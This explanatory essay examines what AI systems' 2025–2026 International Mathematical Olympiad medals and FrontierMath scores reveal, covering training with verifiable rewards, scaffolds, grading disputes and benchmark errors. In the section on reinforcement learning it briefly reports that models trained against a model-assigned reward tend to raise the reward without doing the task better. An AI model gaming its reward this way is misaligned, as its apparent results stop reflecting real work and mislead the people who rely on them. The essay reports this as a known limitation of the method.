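# What AI's olympiad gold medals and FrontierMath scores say about general research ability

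## The olympiad, the benchmark and how models learn mathematics

In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 of 42 points on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students, exactly meeting that year's cutoff for a gold medal. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, the best scores rose from under 2% in late 2024 to near the maximum in September 2026. People drew opposite conclusions from these results about how soon AI will do the work of human researchers. Noam Brown of OpenAI wrote that AI was close to "substantially contributing to scientific discovery", in a post reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's round-up *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025). A month later, in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the mathematician Emily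 Riehl considered the same medals and was "still not worried". Later results did not settle the disagreement. By September 2026 AI systems were solving major open problems, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complained of a "neverending shell game" in which people who had said that such a result would change their minds named a new one instead.

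### The contest

The IMO began in Romania in 1959 and now draws more than 600 students from over 110 countries, according to the IMO's overview. Contestants work alone for four and a half hours on each of two consecutive days. Each day's paper has three problems from algebra, combinatorics, geometry or number theory. The IMO's *Regulations* (2025) allow writing and drawing instruments but forbid books, calculators and computers.

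A solution has to be a complete proof. Two coordinators provided by the host organisation and representatives of the contestant's country compare it with a marking scheme and agree on a whole number of points from 0 to 7. Some problems ask for a number or a formula, but a contestant who finds it without proving anything gets at most 1 point, according to a preview of the 2025 contest by Epoch AI (2025), the research group that runs FrontierMath. Each day normally has an easy, a medium and a hard problem. In most years only a few students, and sometimes none, get the full 42 points.

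Olympiad medals are awarded by rank. Roughly half of the contestants receive one, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of about 1:2:3, so around a twelfth of contestants win gold. The score needed for gold therefore varies with each year's students and problems. Four complete solutions were enough in three of the ten contests before 2025, while the other seven required five. This is why Epoch AI called medals "a fickle metric" for AI. People and models find different problems hard, so when a year's problems are hard for students but easy for models, the gold threshold falls even though the models would score well anyway.

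### The benchmark

FrontierMath problems require an answer but no proof. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) documents the current version, which has 338 problems ranging from advanced undergraduate level to short pieces of research. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. The model submits a small Python function that returns its answer, often an integer, and gets 1 point if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

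A student who answers an olympiad problem with the right number but no argument earns at most a seventh of the marks, while a model that does the same on FrontierMath earns full marks. Machine scoring makes the benchmark easy to run on every new model, but readers can't tell from the score alone whether the model had a proof, a good heuristic or a pattern that happened to give the right answer.

### Learning from answers that a program can check

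The 2025 medal models and the models that Epoch AI tests on FrontierMath are large language models. In pretraining, the first stage of their training, they learn to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. Much of their mathematical prose comes from this stage. *Thinking Machines* (Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen, 2026), a review of the field, describes the result of pretraining as a simulation of the reasoning patterns in human texts, and attributes much of what turns that simulation into usable mathematics to the later stages.

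Pretraining also makes models harder to test, because the training data may contain the test problems or close variants of them. This is called contamination, and a contaminated score may reflect memory more than skill. The IMO is well protected against its exact problems appearing in training data. Countries must propose new problems that no other competition has used, team leaders must warn the jury if they recognise a shortlisted problem, and everyone involved must keep the problems secret until the contest is over. FrontierMath's problems have to stay secret for years. Epoch AI has published twelve of them and keeps the rest private, except that OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has access to a subset.

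Problems closely related to existing mathematics are harder to keep out. One problem on the 2025 USAMO, the American contest that feeds into the IMO, was related to Gabriel graphs, an existing topic. Epoch AI doubted that the organisers expected any contestant to notice. Several language models made the connection but still could not solve the problem. A model that can recall the key idea needs less invention than a student who cannot, although recalling it is not cheating.

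After pretraining comes reinforcement learning. The model makes attempts, and training adjusts it towards those that earned a higher reward. When an automatic check computes the reward, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on training open language models, introduced. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates it with the question "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?", which has an integer answer.

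The answer is 77. Suppose that the model makes four attempts. One of them reaches 77. Another counts 1 as a prime and gets 78, another forgets the 2 and gets 75, and another stops at 17 and gets 58. A program extracts the last number from each attempt, compares it with 77, and hands out the rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0. In a common version of the method, the training process then converts each reward *r* into an "advantage":

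*A* = (*r* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the correct attempt more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable. Training then moves on to other questions and later returns to this one. If all four attempts had been right, or all four wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from them. Lambert reports that many developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

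The program compares only the final number, so an attempt that reaches 77 through two mistakes that cancel gets the same reward as one with correct reasoning. A model can also solve a problem and miss the reward by formatting the answer in an unexpected way, which is why the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls answer-matching "simple but brittle".

The loop is crude but works remarkably well. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, started from a pretrained model and gave it no worked solutions to imitate. They sampled 16 attempts at each question and rewarded only the correctness of the answer and the format of the response. Training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts, or about 5.3 million attempts. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999,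 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew longer, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches when one failed, though the researchers did not directly reward either habit.

Guo and colleagues also found that the method has limits, because reliable rewards are difficult to construct for tasks such as writing. When a second model assigns the reward, the model in training tends to find ways to raise it without doing the task better. Olympiad proofs can't be graded by comparing a single number either, and OpenAI's Alexander Wei said that the 2025 result had required going beyond clear-cut verifiable rewards. Lambert writes that the gains from training on checkable problems carry over to new questions and to "(some) domains" that the model never saw in training. Much of the disagreement over the mathematics results is about how widely the gains carry over to such domains.

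### More computation per answer

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer a question, after training. A model can use more of it by reasoning for longer. Brown said that o1, OpenAI's 2024 reasoning model, thought for seconds, while the olympiad model thought for hours. A model can also make many attempts in parallel. When Guo and colleagues had their model answer each AIME question 16 times and took the most common answer, its score rose from 77.9% to 86.7% with no further training.

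A system can also pick the attempt that looks strongest, a strategy called best-of-*n*. If a model solves a problem on one attempt in five, and its attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 16 succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or about 97%. The system benefits only if it can recognise a good attempt. It can choose the most common numerical answer, but two correct proofs of the same theorem rarely match line for line, so it needs a way to evaluate them.

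The program that organises all this is called a scaffold. It prompts the model repeatedly, checks its attempts and selects among them. Epoch AI's scaffold for FrontierMath is simple. It lets the model run Python code and see the printed output, requires an answer once the conversation reaches 660,000 tokens, and ends the conversation at a million. Google DeepMind's olympiad system explored several solutions in parallel and combined them. The company also gave it a collection of good solutions to earlier problems and general hints on how to approach the IMO.

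The mathematician Terence Tao, a former IMO gold medallist, illustrated how much such help can affect a score by imagining changes to the human contest. The team leader might give students several days per problem, let all six work together, submit only the best of their six solutions, or quietly withdraw the team if none is any good. Students who might not reliably win bronze under the usual rules could then reach gold. Tao therefore declined to comment on any AI result whose method the company had not disclosed in advance. Mowshowitz replied, in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, that almost any ordinary high-school student would still score zero with most of these advantages. Undisclosed help makes it very hard to compare systems with one another or with the students, but resampling cannot improve the score of a model that has no chance of success on any attempt.

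### Proofs in prose and proofs in Lean

Mathematicians write natural-language proofs, which are ordinary prose with symbols and leave out whatever a competent reader can fill in. For example, to show that the sum of two even numbers is even, they can just write 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*). The reader has to judge whether each step follows, which can take hours per line for a long proof by an unknown author.

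Lean is a programming language for proofs in which a computer checks every step. The even-numbers proof would begin by declaring two integers and assuming that each is even. The user then names *a* + *b* as the number whose double is the sum, and Lean confirms the algebra. After each command, Lean either rejects it or lists what remains to be proved. Asperti and colleagues stress that even very careful prose omits a lot of logical detail that the formal version must spell out. In return, as Riehl explained in Scientific American, a human reader needs to understand only the theorem's statement and can leave the computer to check the logic.

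Lean can therefore provide a verifiable reward for a whole proof during training, since the proof either passes or fails. Google's AlphaProof, which solved three of the six IMO problems in 2024, was trained this way and wrote only in Lean. Its correct proofs were not always illuminating. By Epoch AI's account, it solved that year's hardest problem by applying the given property again and again, in a long case-by-case analysis that no person would want to read. General-purpose language models were still poor at Lean in mid-2025, perhaps because they had too few examples to learn from, and both models that achieved gold-medal scores that July wrote their proofs in prose.

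### What a contest leaves out

A student taking an olympiad knows that each problem has a solution, because the country that proposed it had to submit one. The student also knows that the solution needs only school mathematics and can be worked out in an hour or two, and that a jury judged the question worth asking. A researcher often has none of these assurances. The conjecture may be false, out of reach of every known method, or not worth the effort.

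Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, compared the time for each IMO problem, about an hour and a half, with the months or years that good research takes. In July 2025 he guessed that the obstacles to autonomous AI research in mathematics were much the same as in many other jobs, including difficulty with long-term planning and consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, whom Riehl quotes, recalled that he arrived at Cambridge as an undergraduate with an IMO gold medal and "was in no position to help" the research mathematicians there.

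Research also includes deciding what to prove and which concepts to use. David Bessis (2026) writes in *The fall of the theorem economy* that one of his best results is a theorem whose proof takes only a few pages once the preliminaries are right. A contest supplies the preliminaries, so it cannot test whether a model can find them.

FrontierMath problems take longer than olympiad problems, up to several days for a specialist, but in both cases someone else sets the problem and already knows the answer. Epoch AI has since built a separate collection of unsolved problems for which a program can check a proposed solution. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* acknowledges that requiring this check excludes many important questions and favours those that ask for a concrete object or an algorithm, and that AI may turn out to be especially good at such questions.

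### Timelines and three readings

Timelines are estimates of how soon AI will match people at nearly all intellectual work. Short timelines put that within a few years, and long ones put it a decade or more away. Forecasters often give a probability that AI will reach this level, or sometimes a related milestone, by a certain date. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. He did so within weeks of the medals, while Mowshowitz was telling readers that they needed to update their models of the future. Greenblatt based the change on tests of software engineering, where progress had been quick but without the large jump he had thought plausible.

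The general-ability view is that the mathematics results show abilities and methods that will extend to research in general. The narrow-domain view is that they show little more than success in a field unusually suited to automatic reward. The weak-evidence view is that these particular results should have changed a well-informed observer's opinion very little, whatever it was before.

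## What AI systems did at the 2025 and 2026 olympiads

### One point short of gold in 2024

At the 2024 IMO, a year before the medals that started the argument, Google DeepMind missed gold by one point. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points. The gold cutoff was 29, and 58 of the 609 contestants reached it, according to the IMO's *Results* page.

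The systems had a good deal of help from experts, who translated the problems into formal languages such as Lean and then translated the proofs back. The computation took two to three days, as Luong and Lockhart recalled a year later in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025), whereas a student has nine hours for all six problems. However, the systems finished one problem within minutes, according to *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026), a blog post by Cline, a company that makes a coding agent.

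### Two scores of 35

In July 2025, OpenAI's experimental model and an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think worked directly from the official problem statements and wrote their proofs in prose within the students' time limit. Each got full marks on problems 1 to 5 and no marks on problem 6.

*OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the first problem of the 2025 olympiad, which illustrates the task. The problem calls a line in the plane "sunny" if it is not parallel to the x-axis, the y-axis or the line *x* + *y* = 0. For a whole number *n* of at least 3, the points (*a*, *b*) with positive integer coordinates and *a* + *b* ≤ *n* + 1 form a triangle. The contestant has to find every possible number of sunny lines among *n* different lines that together cover these points.

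For *n* = 3 there are six points. Three vertical lines cover them, and none of these lines is sunny. Three sunny lines also work: one through (1, 1) and (2, 2), one through (1, 2) and (3, 1), and one through (1, 3) and (2, 1). Exactly one sunny line is also possible, but a short check rules out exactly two. A contestant who guesses from this that the answer is 0, 1 or 3 for every *n* is right but earns at most one point for the guess.

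The other marks are for the proof. The edge of the triangle contains 3(*n* − 1) points. A line that does not run along a side meets the edge at most twice, so *n* such lines cover at most 2*n* of these points. When *n* is greater than 3, 2*n* is less than 3(*n* − 1), so at least one line must run along a side, and that line is not sunny. Removing it and its points leaves the same problem with *n* − 1 lines and just as many sunny ones. Repeating this step reduces the problem to *n* = 3, and adding sides back produces examples for every larger *n*. The argument is short once someone has thought of counting the points on the edge.

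Of the 630 students who sat the 2025 contest, 72 won gold. Of these, 46 scored 35, which was both the gold cutoff and the most common score in the contest. The other 26 scored higher, including five with the full 42 points. The two AI systems also scored 35, so they would have tied for 27th place, and one point less would have earned them silver.

OpenAI and Google set up their tests differently. Willison collects statements by OpenAI's Alexander Wei and Noam Brown, and Luong and Lockhart give Google's account.

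| | OpenAI's experimental model | Gemini Deep Think |
|---|---|---|
| Graders | Three former IMO medallists, who had to agree unanimously | IMO coordinators, using the same criteria as for students |
| Time | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Within the 4.5-hour limit |
| Tools | No tools and no internet | Natural language from start to finish, with no formal prover |
| Disclosed methods and help | General-purpose reinforcement learning and more test-time compute | Parallel attempts, extra training on theorem-proving data, a corpus of good solutions, general hints about IMO problems |
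| Problem 6 | No solution | No points |
| Published | Proofs of problems 1 to 5 | Its solutions |

Google disclosed more about the help it gave. It "provided Gemini with access to" the corpus of solutions, which could mean that the model learned from them beforehand, as students may, or that it could look them up during the contest, which students may not do. Brown said that OpenAI had also collected and trained on high-quality mathematical data, but that its model retrieved no documents during the test. He and Wei presented the methods as general, with no training specifically for the IMO.

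Wei wrote that the model "knew" it did not have a correct solution to problem 6, and it produced none. For anyone hoping to use such a system, this matters nearly as much as the five successes, because a mathematician can waste hours checking a long false proof.

### What the graders could vouch for

Google's score was official in that the IMO confirmed the submitted solutions were complete and correct, but its review did not cover the system, the process or the model behind them. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, called the proofs clear, precise and mostly easy to follow. In an Agence France-Presse report carried by the Himalaya Times (2025), he also cautioned that the organisers could not verify how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had been involved. Scientific American reported that the IMO could not vouch for the methods or say whether anyone could reproduce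 the results, so outsiders have to rely on both companies' own accounts of all these matters.

OpenAI's score also depends on its graders, since the company had not arranged for IMO coordinators to mark its answers. A few weeks before the contest, Joseph Myers pointed out in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) that the official marking schemes are not public. He wrote that a developer who wanted marks comparable with the students' should therefore already be arranging for the coordinators to do the marking.

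The style of the proofs made this problem worse. A contributor to *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, an online discussion of the results, explained that a clean proof along expected lines is quick to mark, but with a messy or unusual one, coordinators have to work out whether it is valid and agree on how many points to deduct for each gap. OpenAI's proofs were messy and unusual, full of clipped phrases and brief reassurances. An official marker could well have deducted a point that three friendly medallists did not, and one point would have been enough to lose the gold. Losing that point would hardly have changed anyone's view of what the model could do. The proofs are public, so mathematicians can check them for serious errors.

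The same contributor asked whether anyone had posted the exact prompts, since a few added words can make a problem much easier. The contributor would call it cheating if the prompt for problem 4 contained the number 6, which appears in the answer. Publishing the proofs cannot show whether the prompts contained such hints.

### The quarrel over the announcement

OpenAI announced its result on Saturday, 19 July, after the closing ceremony but before the closing party, while Google waited until Monday. Mikhail Samin, a critic of OpenAI, said the companies cooperating with the IMO had met its representatives on 16 July and agreed to announce nothing until 28 July or later. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said his company had delayed its announcement at the IMO board's request and had since received permission to publish.

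Brown replied that OpenAI had spoken to one board member, who asked only that it wait until after the ceremony, and that it had waited. About two months earlier, the IMO had invited OpenAI to enter a Lean version of the contest. OpenAI declined because it was working on proofs in prose, and Brown said nobody had offered it a prose version. Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI had broken no agreement but had failed to honour the competition properly. Because OpenAI stayed outside the process, it has no official marks, which matters more for judging its result.

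### Public models on the same problems

Neither medal-winning model was available to the public in July 2025, and the models that were available did much worse. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on newly released competitions before the problems can enter their training data, found that they scored below 40% on the 2025 IMO, or less than 17 points, when a bronze medal took 19. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* reports that the best of the models released before the contest was Gemini 2.5 Pro, based on the best of four attempts. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company, scored 11.9%, or about five points, as Mowshowitz pointed out when Musk called the gold-medal result "borderline trivial for AI".

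Yichen Huang and Lin Yang then used a scaffold in which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a solution, looked for errors in it and revised it until it passed the checks. They reported correct solutions to five of the six problems, which would be worth 35 points. If that is right, a model that anyone could use already had most of the necessary mathematical ability in July 2025, though its single attempts didn't show it.

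Huang and Yang's result is weaker evidence than either company's because their prompts included hints for particular problems and they checked the solutions themselves. They also acknowledged that someone without mathematical training would find it hard to get the same score. Still, *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) cites their pipeline as evidence that public models of the time could reach gold-medal level.

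Harmonic, a startup, also reported solving five problems, with a system that writes its proofs in Lean. Software verifies these proofs, so lenient grading is not a concern, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem.

### How much the format mattered

Terence Tao was responding to results of this kind when he warned about changes of format. He listed seven, which apply very unevenly to the systems of 2024 and 2025.

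One kind of help Tao considered was the team leader rewriting the questions in a form that the students find easier. DeepMind's experts did something close to this in 2024, but neither company did it in 2025. Another was extra time. Both 2025 systems kept to the time limit, but a data centre can run many lines of reasoning at once. That is similar to an example Tao had imagined, in which the leader puts the students into an expensive machine where months pass while the examiners wait four and a half hours.

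Tao also imagined students with textbooks, calculators, proof assistants and the internet. OpenAI ruled all of these out, while Google's corpus of solutions resembles a textbook if the model could consult it during the contest. Tao's students who share their partial progress are fairly similar to Gemini's parallel thinking. Google's general hints slightly resemble the leader who steers students towards promising approaches, and Huang and Yang's prompts resemble that leader much more closely. Scaffolds routinely submit only the best of several attempts, and MathArena did so openly in its best-of-four setting. OpenAI did not disclose how many attempts its model made.

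The last item was a leader quietly withdrawing a team that does badly. The IMO said that companies had "privately tested closed-source AI models" on the problems, so any company that disliked its score could have withheld it. OpenAI had not entered anything, so nobody would have noticed if it had done this.

Mowshowitz accepted these objections but thought they mattered mainly for comparing models within a fairly narrow band of ability. He argued that if OpenAI ran many copies of its model in parallel, that was fair, because AI systems can do the same in real use. This argument is persuasive for computing power but less persuasive for hints. A laboratory can always run more parallel attempts at an open problem, but nobody can tell the model in advance which method will work. The objection to hints is therefore serious for Huang and Yang's first result but minor for Google's, because general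 advice on how to approach olympiad problems does not raise the same worry. It can't be assessed for OpenAI's result, because OpenAI did not publish its prompts.

### Perfect scores in 2026

At the next contest, in Shanghai in July 2026, two Chinese companies reported perfect scores of 42 points. The social media company Xiaohongshu, also called RedNote, used a model named dots-note-3.0, and Huawei used its system Celia. Seven of the 666 human contestants also got perfect scores, as GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* reports. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, adds that dots-note-3.0 was the lightest of the three models in its family and that the company planned to release it openly.

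According to Xiaohongshu, companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam. They had to submit their answers within a set time, without human intervention, and the IMO's organisers graded the answers. Xiaohongshu called its score the first perfect one by a large language model under the official judging process. The only public evidence for Huawei's score is the company's own statement.

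The most thoroughly documented entry of 2026 did less well. Moshkov and colleagues entered a system built on Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open model from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Official graders gave it 30 points, one above that year's gold cutoff. It got full marks on problems 1, 2, 4 and 5 and one point on each of the other two. Like the students of 2025, it could not use tools or the internet.

Its procedure shows how much work a machine can do in 4.5 hours. For each problem, three versions of the model first wrote 384 attempted proofs, using prompts that suggested different strategies, such as splitting the problem into lemmas or searching for a counterexample. Two of the versions then judged every proof eight times each. The system accepted a proof only if both versions judged it complete and correct every time. If none passed, the system selected up to 16 of the best, sent them back with the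 judges' criticisms for 192 revised attempts, and repeated this for up to eight rounds. At the end, it judged each remaining proof 48 more times and submitted the one with the highest average score.

The four complete solutions were ready within 76 minutes. The full run used about 4,800 hours of processor time on NVIDIA's GB200 chips and generated 2.31 billion tokens. The researchers left the search running after the deadline, but the extra time helped only a little. After nearly eight and a half hours, the search found a better attempt at problem 6, which independent mathematicians unofficially gave 4 points out of 7. The attempt at problem 3 did not improve.

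NVIDIA's system earned gold and DeepMind's 2024 system earned silver, but their mathematical results were nearly equal. Each solved four problems completely, and NVIDIA's two extra points were partial credit. NVIDIA's system improved on DeepMind's mainly in the conditions under which it worked. It needed no translators, wrote in ordinary prose and finished its complete proofs in little more than an hour.

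### What anyone could run by the summer of 2026

In 2025 the public models were far behind the private ones, but by 2026 the gap had nearly closed. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the 2026 problems to four systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. He wrote on LinkedIn that all four scored 42.

More careful tests support Das's results for the strongest models but not for all four. Cline ran eight public models with internet use disabled and published the transcripts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 41, and Moonshot's Kimi K3, to which Das had given full marks, scored 35. The median student scored 16. GPT-5.6 Sol's perfect run cost $3.23. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much smaller open model, scored 30, one point above the cutoff, for 12 cents.

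That cheap gold medal is doubtful. Cline tried each model several times and counted its best score on every problem, which a student at the olympiad can't do, and it left the failed attempts out of the price. The graders were also language models, and Moshkov and colleagues found that such graders can be too generous. The judges in their own system and a separate panel of models both gave its entry about 32 points, while the official graders gave it 30. The whole difference came from problems 3 and 6, where the official graders gave the proofs one point each and the models gave them more. DeepSeek V4 Flash got nine of its 30 points as partial credit on problems 2, 3 and 6, so a similar error would put it below the cutoff. Cline's graders may have been more accurate, though, because they had reference solutions, which NVIDIA's search-time judges lacked.

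*Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) tested a scaffold on formalised versions of the six 2026 problems, with no partial credit. The scaffold solved all six with GPT-5.6 Sol and also with Kimi K3. Because the proofs are formal, the evidence that public models with a scaffold could solve all six problems does not depend on an investor's post or on model graders. The same scaffold passed the 2026 gold thresholds of the international olympiads in physics, chemistry and informatics, with a perfect score in informatics, where hidden test cases check the programs.

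How much a scaffold adds depends on the model. In *AutoFyn Technical Report*, Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues (2026) ran five models on the 2026 problems, each in both its developer's coding agent and AutoFyn, a scaffold they built. AutoFyn starts a new session for each round of work and carries over only written notes, including which approaches failed. It tests claims in a proof by searching small cases for counterexamples and checking the algebra with software. These checks can expose errors but cannot show that a proof is correct.

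Three past medallists reviewed the grading. The open model GLM 5.2 averaged 20.7 points in the ordinary agent, almost the same as the 21 that Cline recorded for it, and 32.0 in AutoFyn. The scaffold thus lifted the same model from well below the gold cutoff to three points above it, the kind of effect Tao had warned about. Even with AutoFyn, the weaker models did not solve problem 3. Claude Fable 5, the strongest model, solved every problem in both set-ups, so the scaffold could not raise its score.

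## How FrontierMath was built and how its scores rose

By late 2024 leading models answered more than 90% of the questions in GSM-8K and MATH, two standard mathematics tests for language models, so scores on these tests barely distinguished between the best models. Epoch AI built a much harder replacement with money from OpenAI. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced the test as hundreds of new problems by more than 60 mathematicians, including professors, IMO question writers and winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

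### Problems that a program can mark

Every problem had to be unpublished and have an answer such as an integer, a matrix or a symbolic expression. A mathematician who wanted to test knowledge of a theorem therefore had to turn it into a calculation that, ideally, nobody could finish without using the theorem.

Contributors also had to make their problems "guessproof", meaning that a solver who skipped the mathematics should have less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer. Other mathematicians reviewed each problem for errors, ambiguity, difficulty and shortcuts. Epoch AI then had a random sample reviewed again and found that about 1 problem in 20 needed correcting, a rate similar to that of other major machine-learning benchmarks.

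The first 300 problems fall into three tiers. Tier 1 is close to hard undergraduate and olympiad problems but allows more advanced tools. Tier 2 is at the level of an advanced graduate student, and Tier 3 resembles the exploratory questions of an early PhD, according to the Chinese news report *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (量子位, 2026).

By April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini could solve around 20% of these problems, Scientific American reported, and Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, moved on to a fourth tier. Professors and postdocs wrote most of its 50 problems. Each spent a few weeks on a short piece of research in their own field and turned the result into a question with a checkable answer. Epoch AI suggested that some of the problems might remain "unsolved by AI for decades", in a description that *AI co-mathematician* (2026) quotes.

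### One problem worked through

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems* presents one example from each fifth of the difficulty range. In the example from the second-easiest fifth, the solver must count the sets of four matrices, *A*₁ to *A*₄, that meet certain conditions. Each matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns of complex numbers and represents a transformation of space. Applying the same transformation twice must change nothing. Three pairs (*A*₁ and *A*₂, *A*₂ and *A*₄, *A*₄ and *A*₃) must satisfy an extra equation, and every other pair must give the same product in either order. Two sets count as the same if a change of coordinates turns one into the other.

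Nobody can search through matrices of this size. The solution starts from noticing that the same rules govern swaps of neighbours in a row of five objects. Swapping the same two neighbours twice changes nothing. Swapping the first two objects and swapping the last two can be done in either order. For overlapping pairs, such as the first and second objects and then the second and third, doing both swaps three times restores the original order. The extra equation for the matrices simplifies to this last condition, (*A*ᵢ*A*ⱼ)³ = *I*, where *I* is the matrix that changes nothing.

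Four such matrices therefore amount to what mathematicians call a representation of *S*₅, the group of all 120 rearrangements of five objects. A standard theory shows that every representation of *S*₅ breaks up into basic blocks. There are seven kinds of block, with sizes 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6, and only the number of blocks of each kind matters. Since the sizes must add up to 1,000, the problem is equivalent to counting the ways to make 1,000 from coins worth 1, 4, 5 and 6, where the 1s, 4s and 5s each come in two designs. A short program gives the answer, 625,243,878,951.

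A blind guess at a twelve-digit number has almost no chance of being right, and a solver who forgets that some coins come in two designs will get an answer that is far off. A computer can do the final count in an instant. Almost all the difficulty is in recognising the group behind the equations, and a model that recognises it gets the point even if it cannot justify the step.

### What a percentage means

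Roughly the easiest quarter of the original problems were at olympiad level. A model that solved all of those and no others would have scored about 25%, as would one that solved a quarter of the problems at every level, but the second would be far more useful to a researcher. The published results did not always distinguish between these cases. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved 32% of the problems overall and 28% of those in Tier 3, which suggests nearly equal success at all levels. But Epoch AI tested the model at a lower reasoning setting and found that it did much better on Tier 1 than on Tiers 2 and 3.

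*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a March 2025 essay by a former IMO silver medallist, took the similar scores across tiers as a sign that the tiers did not measure what is hard for a model. The author argued that if a model does about as well on research problems as on olympiad problems, it is probably neither a good researcher nor a good olympiad contestant, and a similar share of each set of problems happened to need few ideas. The author had no idea what they would conclude if a model scored 60% the next day.

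Breadth of knowledge is part of the explanation. The problems range from number theory to differential geometry. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* points out that no one can know the frontier of all these fields, while a language model has read about them all and may remember the obscure theorem a problem depends on.

### From under 2% to 98%

Tier 4 is small, so its scores are noisy. Epoch AI published two of the 50 problems and tested models on the other 48, so each problem is worth about two percentage points. In July 2025 the record was 6.3%, or three problems, and most leading models solved none (Wolf, 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*). GPT-5 Pro later solved six, one more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes this lead as statistically insignificant. A second run of GPT-5 Pro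 also solved six, and the two runs together solved eight different problems.

The test conditions also changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that Epoch AI raised the token limit tenfold in November 2025 because models kept reaching it, and that it retested only some recent models. The system described in *AI co-mathematician* had no limit on tokens or model calls when it solved 23 of the 48 problems (48%). Epoch AI entered the problems itself, and the developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work on them, so the score is trustworthy. But GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 38% within the ordinary limits, and the new system's lead over it may come as much from extra computation as from better mathematics.

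A single run also understates what models can sometimes do. By October 2025, models had solved nine of the 48 Tier 4 problems at least once. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* put the count at 20. AI Beat's *When an AI writes the math paper* (2026) dates GPT-5.4's 50% score on Tiers 1–3 to about 16 months after the benchmark's launch.

The table below lists leading scores, excluding the higher figures OpenAI reported for o3 and o3-mini from its own internal set-up. The GPT-5 score appears in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), which expresses doubt that such tests measure reasoning at all. The last two rows come from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Their scores are for a corrected version of the benchmark, so they are not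 directly comparable with the rows above.

| Date | System | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Tested by | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Best of six models | under 2% | – | Epoch AI | Besiroglu and colleagues |
| Early 2025 | o3-mini | 11% | – | Epoch AI | *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* |
| April 2025 | o4-mini | about 20% | – | Epoch AI | Scientific American |
| July 2025 | o4-mini | – | 6.3% | Epoch AI | Wolf |
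| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 24.8% | – | Epoch AI | *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | – | 13% | Epoch AI | Epoch AI |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 19% | Epoch AI | Epoch AI |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 38% | Epoch AI | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | AI co-mathematician | – | 48% | Epoch AI | *AI co-mathematician* |
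| Mid-2026 (version 2) | Claude Fable 5 | 87% | 88% | Epoch AI | The Decoder |
| September 2026 (version 2) | GPT-6 Astra | – | 98% | OpenAI | OpenAI |

GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, or 40 of the 41 private problems left in the tier. It also solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved. By then, 14 months after the tier's launch, every Tier 4 problem had been solved by at least one model, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

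### The errors in the benchmark

OpenAI found more errors than expected while testing its models on FrontierMath, and Epoch AI began its own review. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 looked for suspicious problems, and mathematicians then checked the ones they found. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that most of the flags were probably valid.

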